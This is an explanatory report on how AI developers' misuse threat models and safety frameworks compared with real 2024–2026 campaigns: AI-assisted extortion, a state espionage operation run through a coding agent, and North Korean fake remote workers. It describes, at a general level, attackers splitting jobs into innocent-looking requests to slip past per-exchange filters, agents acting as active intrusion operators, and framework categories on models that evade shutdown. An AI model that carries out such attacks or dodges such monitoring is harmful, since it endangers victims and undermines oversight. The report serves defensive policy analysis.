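# Real AI-enabled attack campaigns that developers' threat models did not anticipate, 2024 to 2026

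## What a misuse threat model is and how a real case can fall outside it

Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude language models, reported in August that North Korean operatives had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies, and that a criminal had used the company's coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the same tool against roughly 30 companies and government agencies. These three operations did not fit the kinds of misuse that AI developers had prepared for.

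Developers base that preparation on threat models, which describe in advance who might cause harm with a system, by what steps, and how severe the harm would be. They adopted the practice from computer security and national security. A general-purpose language model can be misused in more ways than anyone can test, so developers have to choose which ones to test for. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the task as finding "concrete plausible ways" in which people could do severe harm with a model's abilities.

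### The parts of a threat model

Most misuse threat models can be broken down into pathways, each with four parts: an actor, something the actor needs but lacks, what the AI contributes, and the harm that follows. A threat model usually includes several pathways.

For example, a novice wants to make money from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. He has a computer and a few weeks to spare, but he can't write the program. That skill is the missing ingredient, and a model supplies it if it writes the code and finds the fault when the code fails. The harm is the locked files, the lost working days and the ransom.

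Developers have to define each part of a threat model precisely before they can use it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), for instance, defines a novice as a person with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend, and counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. With a looser definition, a developer could reach almost any conclusion about what a novice can do.

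The parts depend on one another. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an analysis of accounts that Anthropic had banned, cite the traditional formula in which risk is threat times vulnerability times impact. If any factor is zero, so is the product, because an attack that lacks an ingredient fails. (For their own scoring of accounts they add the components instead. Someone who has built working malware with Claude but has no known victim yet would score zero under multiplication, and they want to catch him early.)

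A model's uplift is how much more an actor can do with it than without it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 novices a year attempt a ransomware attack, that 1 in 100 succeeds using only search engines and forum posts, that 5 in 100 succeed with the model's help, and that each success costs a victim $200,000. The model then accounts for 40 extra successful attacks and $8 million of extra damage a year. If novices succeeded just as often without the model, its uplift would be zero, even if its answers looked alarming.

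One real criminal resembled the novice. From January 2025 he advertised ransomware on internet forums for $400 to $1,200 a package, and Anthropic judged that he could not have built or repaired its core components, such as the encryption, without Claude. His case fits a simple chain only partly, because he sold to other criminals, who got the capability they lacked without using Claude themselves. A count of Claude's malicious users would have missed them.

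### From the chain to tests, thresholds and safeguards

What attackers lack determines what a developer tests. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Google DeepMind, 2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues call a stage of an attack a bottleneck when it presents the attacker with significant hurdles. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, data from past breaches and experts' estimates of what each stage costs, then looked for tests of the costly stages. They argue that expensive stages have limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups, and they see a collapse in those costs as the main danger from AI.

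For the ransomware novice, a developer might set the model programming tasks of the kind he cannot do, or run a controlled trial comparing inexperienced people who use the model with others who use ordinary tools. The developer then compares the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. Developers tie this threshold to a test score, and if the model reaches it, the safeguards must be in place before release. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its paper *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found that cyber thresholds cluster around two abilities: substantially helping people with limited expertise, and carrying out a whole attack without human intervention.

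In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the company's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. This means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards.

The choice of safeguards also depends on the chain. If the AI's contribution is a recognisable piece of malicious code, developers can train the model to refuse the request or screen its output with a classifier (an automated filter). But an attacker may split the job into small requests that each look innocent, or spread them over several accounts. A filter that checks one exchange at a time will then miss the attack, so the developer has to monitor patterns of use over days or restrict some abilities to vetted customers.

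If a threat model omits a pathway, developers do not build a test for it, and any protection against it comes from safeguards meant for something else. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to revise threat models continually, since attackers adapt AI tools in ways that developers may not have foreseen in the original exercise.

### Severe harm and everyday abuse

Developers divide misuse between two sets of rules. One is the frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and covers only severe harms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features that make a risk suitable for such a framework: the model adds danger beyond existing tools, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible pathway to it, and it could be immediate or irreversible.

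Real cases often fall outside a threat model because the harm they cause is not severe enough. A framework's or law's harm threshold is the smallest harm it counts as severe enough to govern, and companies have set theirs very high. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets it at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. (OpenAI was rewriting that text by August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).) OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that meets its legal duties, uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of losses, from a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no number and refers to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. The invented novices, with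 their $8 million a year, would not meet any of these three standards.

Misuse that falls below a framework's harm threshold still violates the developer's usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with a model and applies to a $500 fraud as much as to a large one. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates serious violations. It bans accounts, passes technical traces of the activity to authorities and other companies, and uses what it learns to build new classifiers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of harm, including scams, surveillance and influence operations. Cases in most of these areas would rarely come near a framework's harm threshold.

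Companies choose which risks to cover in their frameworks and which to handle through usage policies and monitoring, and they change those choices. In April 2025 OpenAI removed manipulation from its framework and said it would address such risks through its terms of service and by monitoring use after release (Fortune, 2025). This affects when misuse is likely to be found, because under a framework the developer must test before release, whereas a threat-intelligence team mostly finds abuse after it has begun.

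That team's work can also lead a developer to update its framework. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who look for risks missing from their lists by studying how people use released models, and who can then apply the four features to decide whether a new risk belongs in the framework. The public learned of the extortion and espionage operations through reports by Anthropic's team. The FBI had already reported the older North Korean scheme, and Anthropic added an account of how the workers used Claude.

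### The stages of an intrusion

Two of the three operations were intrusions, and threat models for cyberattacks follow the stages of an intrusion. Rodriguez and colleagues use a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin. In reconnaissance, the attacker studies the target's staff, software and internet-facing machines. In weaponisation he prepares the malicious program or document, and in delivery he gets it to the victim, often by a deceptive e-mail. He then gets in through a flaw (exploitation), installs something that lets him return (installation), and sets up a channel for sending orders to the compromised machine (command and control). In the seventh stage he carries out the purpose of the attack.

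In an attack on a large organisation, much of the work comes between breaking into the network and completing the attack. Attackers collect passwords and use them for lateral movement, moving from the first compromised computer to others in the same network, until they reach the data they want. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, divides all this into much finer categories.

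Espionage, ransomware and data extortion share most of these stages and differ at the end. A spy copies files quietly, a ransomware gang encrypts them, and a data extortionist steals them and demands payment not to publish them, but may not encrypt anything. A fraudulent remote worker skips nearly all the stages because the employer gives him an account, so a threat model built on the stages of an intrusion covers little of what he does.

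In March 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues found that tests of AI models concentrated on one step of the attack sequence, exploiting vulnerabilities. Reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access to a compromised system had received far less study, although the models showed significant potential at those steps.

### An advisor and an agent

A chatbot that gives advice returns only text, so a novice attacker has to carry out the steps themselves. They ask how to do something, try the answer, and come back with the error message. Even with good advice, their time and skill limit what they can do and how many victims they can handle at once.

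An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, as well as answering questions. The software around it, called scaffolding, gives it those tools, a memory and a sequence of tasks. The model issues a command, receives the result and chooses the next step, and a person may check on it only occasionally. Claude Code, the tool used in the extortion and espionage cases, is an agent for programmers. An agent may also advise the attacker, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes Claude as both technical consultant and active operator in the extortion case.

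This changes the missing ingredient in the chain. Advice mainly supplies knowledge, so a threat model built around advice focuses on people who lack knowledge. An agent also supplies labour, so it can help experienced attackers too, since they may be short of workers. Anthropic concluded from the extortion case that the link between an attacker's sophistication and the complexity of his attack no longer holds. An analyst can't safely infer a skilled team from a complicated intrusion.

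The ransomware example fixed the number of attempts at 1,000 because there were 1,000 novices. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that with agents, the number of attacks may come to depend on what the AI can do instead of on how many attackers exist.

Agents are also harder to measure. The same model does better inside better scaffolding, which attackers can build after release, so OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound. A list of attack techniques doesn't capture the difference an agent makes, either. Guru and colleagues gave their maximum risk score to the espionage group GTG-1002 (Anthropic assigns GTG numbers to groups or people it finds misusing its models), though dozens of medium-risk actors each used about as many ATT&CK techniques. The group stood out for how its agent chained the techniques together, which ATT&CK had no entry for.

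### Three ways of falling outside

A real case can fall outside a developer's threat model because the developer didn't name the pathway, considered the harm too small to count, or misjudged when the harm would occur, who would cause it or how. Whether a case falls outside also depends on which developer's threat model is used and on its date. By January 2026, for example, Meta had a threshold for large-scale fraud and scams, while the cyber thresholds of the other Frontier Model Forum members centred on attacks against computer systems.

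A threat model fails most plainly when it doesn't name the pathway an attacker uses. Suppose the developer considered only software that locks files, but the novice has the model sort through stolen documents and draft threats to publish them. Training the model to refuse requests for ransomware does little here, since he never makes one. Outsiders can seldom prove that a developer failed to name a pathway, though, because developers publish only part of their reasoning (Anthropic redacts some of its risk reports), and a danger missing from the public text may appear in an internal one. The evidence usually supports only the narrower claim that no published threat model named the pathway.

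When a case falls outside the threat model because the harm was too small, the developer had foreseen the pathway and deliberately left it to the usage policy. Such a case raises the question of whether the bar is in the right place, but it isn't evidence of poor foresight. OpenAI defends its high bar as a way of giving the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. But a bar applied to each incident separately misses harm that adds up across many. Forty attacks at $200,000 each would not count as a $1 billion incident, and neither would 5,000, even though their total would be $1 billion. The Frontier Model Forum lists as unresolved how to treat uplift that accumulates across many novices, compared with uplift that lets one actor cause enormous harm.

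A misjudged pathway is one that the developer named and took seriously but expected later, from other actors or by other means. For example, ransomware might appear a year earlier than predicted. An experienced gang might use the model to reach more victims when the tests had measured only how much it helps beginners, or an agent might combine freely available tools when the developer was looking for newly invented ones. Anthropic wrote of the espionage campaign that it had predicted these capabilities would keep developing, but that the speed at which they had done so at scale stood out. The actor behind the campaign did not fit the usual frameworks either. As late as February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum observed that frameworks generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although such groups may be able to do the greatest harm.

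## What developers and governments expected before mid-2025

Between September 2023 and May 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published frontier safety frameworks, and all but Meta revised theirs. Governments and companies also published forecasts, test results and accounts of early misuse. These documents all predate Anthropic's reports on the three operations, so they show what each organisation was preparing for.

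Developers and governments foresaw a good deal. In May 2024 Google described automated attacks on poorly defended organisations, close to what the extortionist did a year later. In January 2025 its analysts reported that North Koreans were using its chatbot to apply for jobs. Expectations were weaker on timing, on how much harm seemed worth planning for, and on the wide range of cases in which a model does more than give advice but still needs a human.

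### Cyber thresholds in the published frameworks

Anthropic published the earliest of these frameworks, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) in December, and Google with its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. In February 2025, Google replaced its framework with a second version, also titled *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), and Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework*. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April, and Anthropic published version 2.2 of its policy in May. The companies treated cyberattacks quite differently from one another.

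| Framework | Cyber ability that would call for stronger safeguards | Harm the company had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | None specific to cyber; any ability that substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Developing high-value exploits against well-defended targets, or carrying out a whole operation from a detailed plan, without human intervention | Death or severe harm to many people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
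| Google, May 2024 | Fully automating opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations, or enabling an amateur to carry out severe attacks | Severe harm, with no figure |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to May 2025 | None; a promise to keep assessing sophisticated destructive attacks | Catastrophic harm, with no figure |
| Google, February 2025 | Drastically cutting the cost of attacks on weakly defended organisations, or cutting the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold | Severe harm, with no figure |
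| Meta, February 2025 | Automated break-ins to well-protected corporate networks, automated use of critical unknown flaws, or large-scale automated scams | Large-scale, devastating harm, with no figure |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |

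Anthropic's 2023 policy covered cyber only indirectly. A model needed stronger safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe by spreading an ability to more people, lowering costs or enabling new methods of attack. Anthropic started with biological weapons and planned to work out cyber threat models with experts before the risks became substantial. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this general test with specific thresholds for helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and for automating AI research. It put cyber operations on a separate list of abilities that needed investigation. Anthropic said it did not yet know where to set a cyber threshold, and that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because similar abilities could help defenders.

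Versions 2.1 and 2.2 kept that wording. According to Anthropic's list of versions, the next version took effect in February 2026, so the company had no formal cyber threshold during the extortion operation or the espionage campaign.

For each ability with a threshold, Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and most consequential threat models and had not overlooked any that carried substantial risk. Cyberattacks had no threshold, so Anthropic had no such duty for them. It promised instead to consult experts, test models before or after release, and record notable results.

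OpenAI had a cyber threshold from the start. Its 2023 scale rated risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and the company could release a model if the risk was no higher than Medium once safeguards were in place. A model reached Medium in cybersecurity if it made operators more than twice as fast at key tasks, such as moving through a network, finding valuable information or avoiding detection. If a Medium model cut a team's time per intrusion from 40 hours to 19, the team could attack about twice as many victims in the same time, and OpenAI's rules would still have allowed the release.

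In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels from its framework, as they had played no part in its operations. It also required a risk to be "net new" before tracking it, meaning that the outcome could not be achieved with the tools of 2021 at the same scale, by the same kind of actor or for the same cost. A familiar crime could therefore qualify if AI made it far cheaper or allowed people to commit it who couldn't have before.

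Google revised its two thresholds in a way that later events seemed to support. In 2024 the first required full automation and the second required an amateur attacker. In 2025 a drastic fall in cost was enough to meet the first, and full automation was just one example of how that could happen. The second no longer mentioned amateurs, and Google explained that a model at that level could help "fairly well-resourced threat actors" attack important businesses, government bodies and critical infrastructure more often.

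The companies also measured uplift from different starting points. OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021, while Google's second cyber threshold used the AI of 2024. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. If an attack cost $1 million in 2021, $400,000 with the AI of 2024 and $80,000 with a new model, the new model would reduce the cost more than twelvefold from 2021 but only fivefold from 2024, which is short of Google's tenfold mark.

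Fraud had almost no place in these frameworks. OpenAI came closest to covering it in 2023, in its persuasion category. It said that a model as persuasive as typical human writing would significantly aid ordinary scammers and spear phishers, who send deceptive messages tailored to one person. It compared the effect to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. But it rated this only a Medium risk, which allowed it to release such a model, and in 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI argued that many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and replied that it did not relieve the company of responsibility.

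Anthropic left persuasion out because it did not yet understand the ability well enough, and it dealt with fraud through its Usage Policy. Unlike the other developers, Meta listed among the outcomes it wanted to prevent widespread economic damage from scams that a model could run from beginning to end, such as romance baiting, in which a swindler courts a victim for weeks before asking for money. But that scenario doesn't describe a North Korean programmer who deceives an employer to draw a salary.

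### What tests and early misuse reports had shown

In 2024 and early 2025, developers believed that their models fell short of the thresholds. Google DeepMind (2024) considered the risks beyond what models at the time could pose, and Google aimed to have its framework running by early 2025, which it expected to be well before the dangers arrived. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, had so far been too weak to pose severe biological or cyber risks, but it warned that systems able to create such risks would come soon.

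A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction. Hacking played no part in that decision. Anthropic tested the model's cyber skills with exercises that required it to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text, but the company had no cyber threshold.

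Developers tried to design their tests around the worst case. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for testing a version of the model that almost never refused, with the best scaffolding available. Anthropic likewise assumed that attackers might bypass a model's refusals or steal the model, and tested versions without safety training.

The timing of tests depended mainly on changes to the model. Anthropic and Google measured these changes in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its three-month interval to six months because the shorter schedule had led its teams to test often at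 the expense of testing thoroughly.

Under this schedule, a new product built on an existing model did not automatically trigger a full assessment at Anthropic, though the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could order one. A coding agent that greatly extended an old model's reach might have gone months without a full assessment. OpenAI's 2025 framework was stricter and covered any agent that substantially advanced what AI systems could do.

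Reports of actual misuse supported the view that the danger was still small. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that they had shut down the accounts of five state-affiliated groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The hackers had mostly used OpenAI's models for research, translation, fixing code and drafting deceptive messages. OpenAI concluded that its models had given them only limited, incremental help beyond what they could get from tools without AI.

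Google's threat analysts came to a similar view in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025). Government-backed hackers were using Gemini, Google's chatbot, to work faster, but the analysts had not seen them develop novel abilities with it. The analysts also found North Korean users researching jobs and drafting cover letters, and connected this with the country's scheme for placing covert IT workers in Western companies. Yet the framework Google issued in February 2025 had no threshold for this kind of misuse. Anthropic's account of the scheme came in August 2025.

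Rodriguez and colleagues were more worried because they asked which resource-intensive stages of an attack AI might make easy. The reports from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google covered only what hackers had achieved so far. Companies can't report misuse they don't detect, and newer models soon replaced the ones in these reports. A hacker's use of a chatbot as a translator in 2023 is weak evidence of what he would do with an agent in 2025.

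In January 2024, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It expected AI to help novices gain access to systems and gather information. It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 and would remain limited to groups with expertise, money and good data for training AI.

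In May 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. It expected that skilled people would still have to be involved, but that they would automate parts of an attack. The espionage campaign began four months later, and whether it contradicted this forecast depends on how much of the work Claude did alone.

### How large a harm deserves a threshold

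These frameworks plausibly rested on six assumptions, but the documents support some of them much better than others, and hindsight makes it easy to see simple mistakes that may not have been made. The best-supported assumption is that only very large harms need thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted it openly and set their thresholds at hundreds of billions of dollars in harm.

Anthropic narrowed the scope further in 2023, counting only damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened otherwise. It excluded broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part. A fraudulent employee who relies on a chatbot for every e-mail and every line of code is hard to classify under that rule, because without the model he might have lost the job in a week or found a friend to help him.

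In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the High level in cybersecurity was meant to catch a model that "significantly" automated and scaled up existing cyberattacks, many of which would be ordinary crimes. It makes sense to set a capability threshold well short of the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, because safeguards take time to build. But if each crime cost its victim $1 million, criminals would need 200,000 victims to do $200 billion of damage, and the framework gives no guidance on how much the first few dozen victims should count.

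The assumption fits Google less well. Google gave no figure for severe harm, and its threshold for automated attacks concerned targets that people with limited expertise could already hit. It worried that automation would make such attacks cheap and let criminals carry them out at scale. In 2025 it cautioned that nobody knew how closely its thresholds would correspond to real-world harm.

In 2023 OpenAI also called its first list of risks almost certainly not exhaustive, and it assigned its Preparedness team to watch for misuse that might justify a new category. The framework therefore allowed OpenAI to add a case like the remote workers if someone judged the harm large enough.

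### Who attacks, and with what skill

The frameworks reflect a fear that AI would let unskilled people carry out complex attacks, and none of them states that a complex attack implies a skilled attacker. Google's 2024 threshold for amateurs describes exactly this case, in which a person without the usual expertise carries out an attack that once required it at nearly every stage.

The documents do support a weaker belief, that a complex attack still implied a skilled attacker. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that executing a cyberattack was "a scarce skill that is generally learned from experience", and in 2024 Google made the same point about severe attacks. In its first forecast, the NCSC also expected advanced uses of AI to remain limited to experts. An investigator who saw a complicated intrusion in early 2025 and inferred a capable team would have been making the same assumption as these organisations.

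In 2023 Anthropic predicted more specifically that AI would increase the danger from non-state attackers, including hackers, terrorists and industrial spies, before any others. It excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, and left both these and states themselves to later safety levels. For security against model theft, the 2024 and 2025 versions of its safety policy similarly excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, because the company expected further testing to show that the model gave such attackers no meaningful help.

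That order makes sense if a model mainly supplies knowledge, which a state's hackers already have. But an agent that carries out the work could help a state just as soon.

OpenAI and Google made more allowance for this. OpenAI's Medium level in 2023 included low-level actors, possibly working for states, who used known methods and bought their tools. Its 2025 framework gave "professional hackers automating and scaling cyberattacks" as an example of malicious users. The closest match to the espionage campaign is in Google's second version, which combined fairly well-resourced attackers with the theft of sensitive information from well-defended organisations seven months before the campaign.

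### Advice, agents and the ground between them

Developers considered that models might carry out attacks themselves as well as advise people. In 2023, OpenAI's High risk level covered a model that could execute a whole operation from a detailed plan, and its model autonomy category covered misuse that adapts to its surroundings and evades attempts to shut it down. Google wrote about full automation five months later.

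Anthropic's planned safeguard tests still focused on whether a model would reveal dangerous information. In 2023, it required that expert testers try and fail to extract information that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, still used the word "information". This test works well for weapons, where an attacker may lack instructions. But an agent can do harm without revealing anything secret, for example by using stolen passwords and textbook methods to log in to a thousand machines.

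Developers also treated autonomy as partly separate from cyberattacks, and by 2025 they had made it less prominent. OpenAI put long-range autonomy in a category for further research and considered the threat models too immature to set a threshold. Long-range autonomy meant the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack through a long series of actions without human direction. In February 2025, Google removed its autonomy category, moved most of the advanced risk into a new section on AI systems that undermine human control, and judged that released models needed no heightened safeguards against misuse of autonomy.

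Anthropic had already turned its threshold for self-replication into a checkpoint at which it would test further and speed up its preparations. It set the checkpoint at software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. All this work was largely about models that copy themselves, acquire resources or escape control. None of the categories covered the more ordinary problem of a criminal running an obedient agent on somebody else's network.

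The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* identified this gap when the April 2025 text appeared. It criticized the High threshold as vague and objected to the emphasis on automation, since AI might help human attackers enormously before it automated their work. OpenAI's wording partly allowed for this, because it gave full automation as one way among others to remove a bottleneck.

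Google's cost test worked better for this problem. Suppose a criminal needs 500 hours for a series of intrusions without an agent and 40 with one. The attack is not fully automated, because he still chooses the victims and approves the important steps. But his labour cost has fallen by a factor of more than twelve, and if the agent costs little, a developer measuring cost would notice.

### Novel techniques and familiar ones

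Anthropic's later texts most strongly support the idea that danger begins with novel or expert-level techniques. From October 2024 the company's stated concern was "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were new chains of zero-day exploits (ways to use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about), complex malware, and extensive, hard-to-detect intrusions. A thief can copy a company's files with freely available tools, without sophistication and without destroying anything. But extensive, hard-to-detect intrusions resemble an espionage campaign, so the passage was broader than the quoted phrase.

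There is a reasonable argument for focusing on novel attacks. Defenders have no fix ready for an unknown flaw, and such flaws are scarce enough to limit what most attackers can do. OpenAI relied on this argument when it set its High threshold in 2023. It reasoned that weaker exploits were already cheap to buy, so a model that produced more of them would not relieve a shortage. It based its Critical level on the view that novel operations generally pose the most serious threat.

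This argument considers only the damage from a single attack and leaves out cases where attackers are short of working hours. OpenAI partly answered it in the same table, leaving vulnerability discovery out of the lower levels because it thought the harm came from building an exploit and using it against a target. By 2025, OpenAI's High level referred to the volume of existing attacks, which Google had treated as important from the beginning. The assumption therefore accurately describes Anthropic's wording, partly describes OpenAI's, and is wrong about Google's.

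Google, by contrast, recommended only moderate protection against theft for models that reached its cyber thresholds, partly because better AI might also help defenders. If it did, the net harm from a stolen model would be uncertain, and stricter protection would slow down useful work.

### Recognising abuse and cutting it off

Developers' everyday safeguards largely depended on harmful use being visible in the request. In 2023 Anthropic trained its models to refuse harmful requests and ran a classifier over prompts and answers to find harmful ones. Such measures do little to stop a fraudulent remote worker who asks for help fixing a bug or writing a polite reply to his manager.

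Google and OpenAI knew about this limitation. In 2024 Google noted that misuse of a dangerous ability may be hard to tell apart from beneficial use. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave examples of safeguards the company might use once a model reached the High level, which it believed no model had yet done. These included monitoring patterns across many requests and having people investigate what the automated systems found. The documents therefore support only a modest version of the assumption: companies relied on refusals and filters for released models, and tied their more ambitious monitoring plans to future ones.

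The last assumption is that a provider can always cut off an abuser. The clearest statement of it is in the forum post about OpenAI's framework, whose author considered cyber and biological misuse relatively low-stakes for models that a company hosts itself, because the company can withdraw a model that people clearly misuse. The author thought small-scale misuse would probably come first, and that somebody would notice it before anything large happened.

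OpenAI used similar reasoning in one of its safety claims, which held that even if a model helped with a harmful task, monitors could still catch the user before the misuse reached an unacceptable scale. OpenAI recognized that banned users might return, so it suggested identity checks to stop them from opening many new accounts and proposed that testers try to create accounts without being detected.

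Anthropic and Google worried more about someone stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief could remove the safeguards and run the model privately, where the developer could not cut off access. Meta released the weights of its main models publicly, so it already had no way to cut off anyone who had downloaded them.

For hosted models, the assumption holds only if the provider notices the misuse in time, and attackers who use agents leave it less time to do so. If a criminal using an agent can rob one organisation a day and the provider takes two weeks to spot the pattern, he will have robbed 14 organisations before the provider bans him. That would still count as early detection under a framework concerned with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

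## North Korean remote workers who rely on language models

North Korea's remote workers are hard for AI providers to notice because they mostly ask for help with ordinary office work. Thousands of them hold programming jobs at foreign companies under false names and pass much of their pay to the state. Since 2024 they have used language models to win the jobs and to do them. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the workers it had found on Claude seemed unable to do the work without it. If so, North Korea no longer has to train workers for years before they can earn a Western engineer's salary.

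### The scheme before language models

Microsoft, which calls the workers Jasper Sleet, has tracked them since early 2020. According to its report *Jasper Sleet* (June 2025), a worker who wants an American job first steals an American identity, rents one from a willing person or buys forged papers. He then sets up an e-mail account, a LinkedIn profile and a portfolio of supposed past work, and applies, often through a staffing agency.

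The worker also needs a paid accomplice in the employer's country, known as a facilitator, who helps him pass the background check and may stand in for him if the employer insists on meeting in person. The company ships his laptop to the facilitator's address. The facilitator plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from China, Russia or North Korea, while the employer sees an American internet connection. A house full of these laptops is called a laptop farm. The salary goes into an account that the facilitator has opened or lent, and from there to North Korea.

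The scheme was already large before chatbots worked well. The US government found that more than 300 American companies had unknowingly hired these workers between 2020 and 2022. One laptop farm in Arizona, exposed in May 2024, allegedly helped to place over 300 people, according to an April 2025 report by Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses.

Managers hold the workers to earnings targets. In February 2026 GitLab, which hosts software projects, described the private records of an eight-person group that it believes operates from Beijing. The group's manager compared each member's quarterly earnings with a target. His performance reviews from 2020 also covered party values, laundry and who cut the others' hair. The US Treasury has described a similar arrangement in Russia. Greig reported in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (2026)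 that in October 2026 the Treasury sanctioned a man whose job was to monitor workers there and make sure they met their targets.

KnowBe4, which trains companies' staff to recognise scams, unknowingly hired a North Korean worker as a principal software engineer in 2024. *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024), the company's detailed account, reports that he passed four video interviews, and a background check came back clean because the identity he used belonged to a real American. His new laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. The security team noticed at 9:55 p.m. on 15 July and cut the machine off by about 10:20, and he took no data. The only use of AI that the company identified was to alter the stock picture he used as his photograph, and he appeared in the video interviews himself.

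### Where the models came in

In October 2024 Microsoft found a public online folder belonging to suspected North Korean workers. It held their photographs and AI-improved versions of them, along with résumés, guides to identity theft and a sheet for tracking work and payments. The workers had used a face-swapping app to put their own faces on stolen documents. Microsoft also saw workers experimenting with voice-changing software.

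GitLab found a team working on a much larger scale. By September 2024 it controlled 135 fake identities, supposedly from eleven countries, most often Serbia. The team blended social media photographs with AI-generated images to create faces for fake passports, and ran the accounts with scripts that contacted potential clients. It passed just over 40% of the identity checks it attempted. Most of this was conventional automation, and a language model would have added little.

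Companies disagree about how often workers disguise their faces in live interviews. By June 2025, Microsoft had not itself seen workers combine fake voice and video, but Okta had already reported that suspected North Korean applicants were using real-time deepfakes. Biometric Update's *GitHub reveals how North Korean hackers create synthetic identities to infiltrate businesses* cites Pindrop's figure that a quarter of North Korea-linked applicants used them, though Pindrop sells deepfake detection software and so has an interest in a high number.

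The use of chatbots is better documented, because their makers can read the requests. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) covered nearly the whole process six months before Anthropic's report did. The users had ChatGPT write résumés matched to particular job advertisements and then invent other people to act as referees. They wrote posts to recruit Americans who would host laptops. They appear to have used ChatGPT during interviews to answer technical and personal questions. Once hired, they used it to write code, message colleagues, and explain why they avoided video calls or logged in from the wrong country.

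OpenAI banned dozens of accounts but could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. It linked them to North Korea because their methods matched those Microsoft and Google had described. In June it published a second case study, *Deceptive Employment Scheme: IT worker activity* (2025), which describes organisers trying to generate résumés automatically from job descriptions and stored personas. They also seemed to be hiring contractors, some apparently in Africa, to pose as applicants.

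Okta's April 2025 report focused on the facilitators, who were managing job applications for dozens of workers, each with several identities. They signed up for AI services that translate and summarise messages, fill in application forms, and conduct practice interviews by webcam. They also used platforms meant for recruiters. Okta suspects they advertised jobs like the ones they wanted to study the letters real applicants sent. But Okta could see only that they had logged in to these services, and it inferred the rest from what each service does.

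Anthropic's report gives the best picture of what happens after a worker is hired. It divided the activity on the accounts it had linked to the scheme as follows:

| Use of Claude | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Frontend development (the part of a website or app that users see) | 61% |
| Scripting and general programming | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Backend development (servers and databases) | 3% |

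About 80% of the usage was consistent with someone who already had a job. These figures are rough, and they can't be used to estimate how many workers were involved, because Anthropic gave the number of accounts only as "a large number". The four categories also add up to 100%, but none covers e-mails or invented career histories, which Anthropic describes as important uses.

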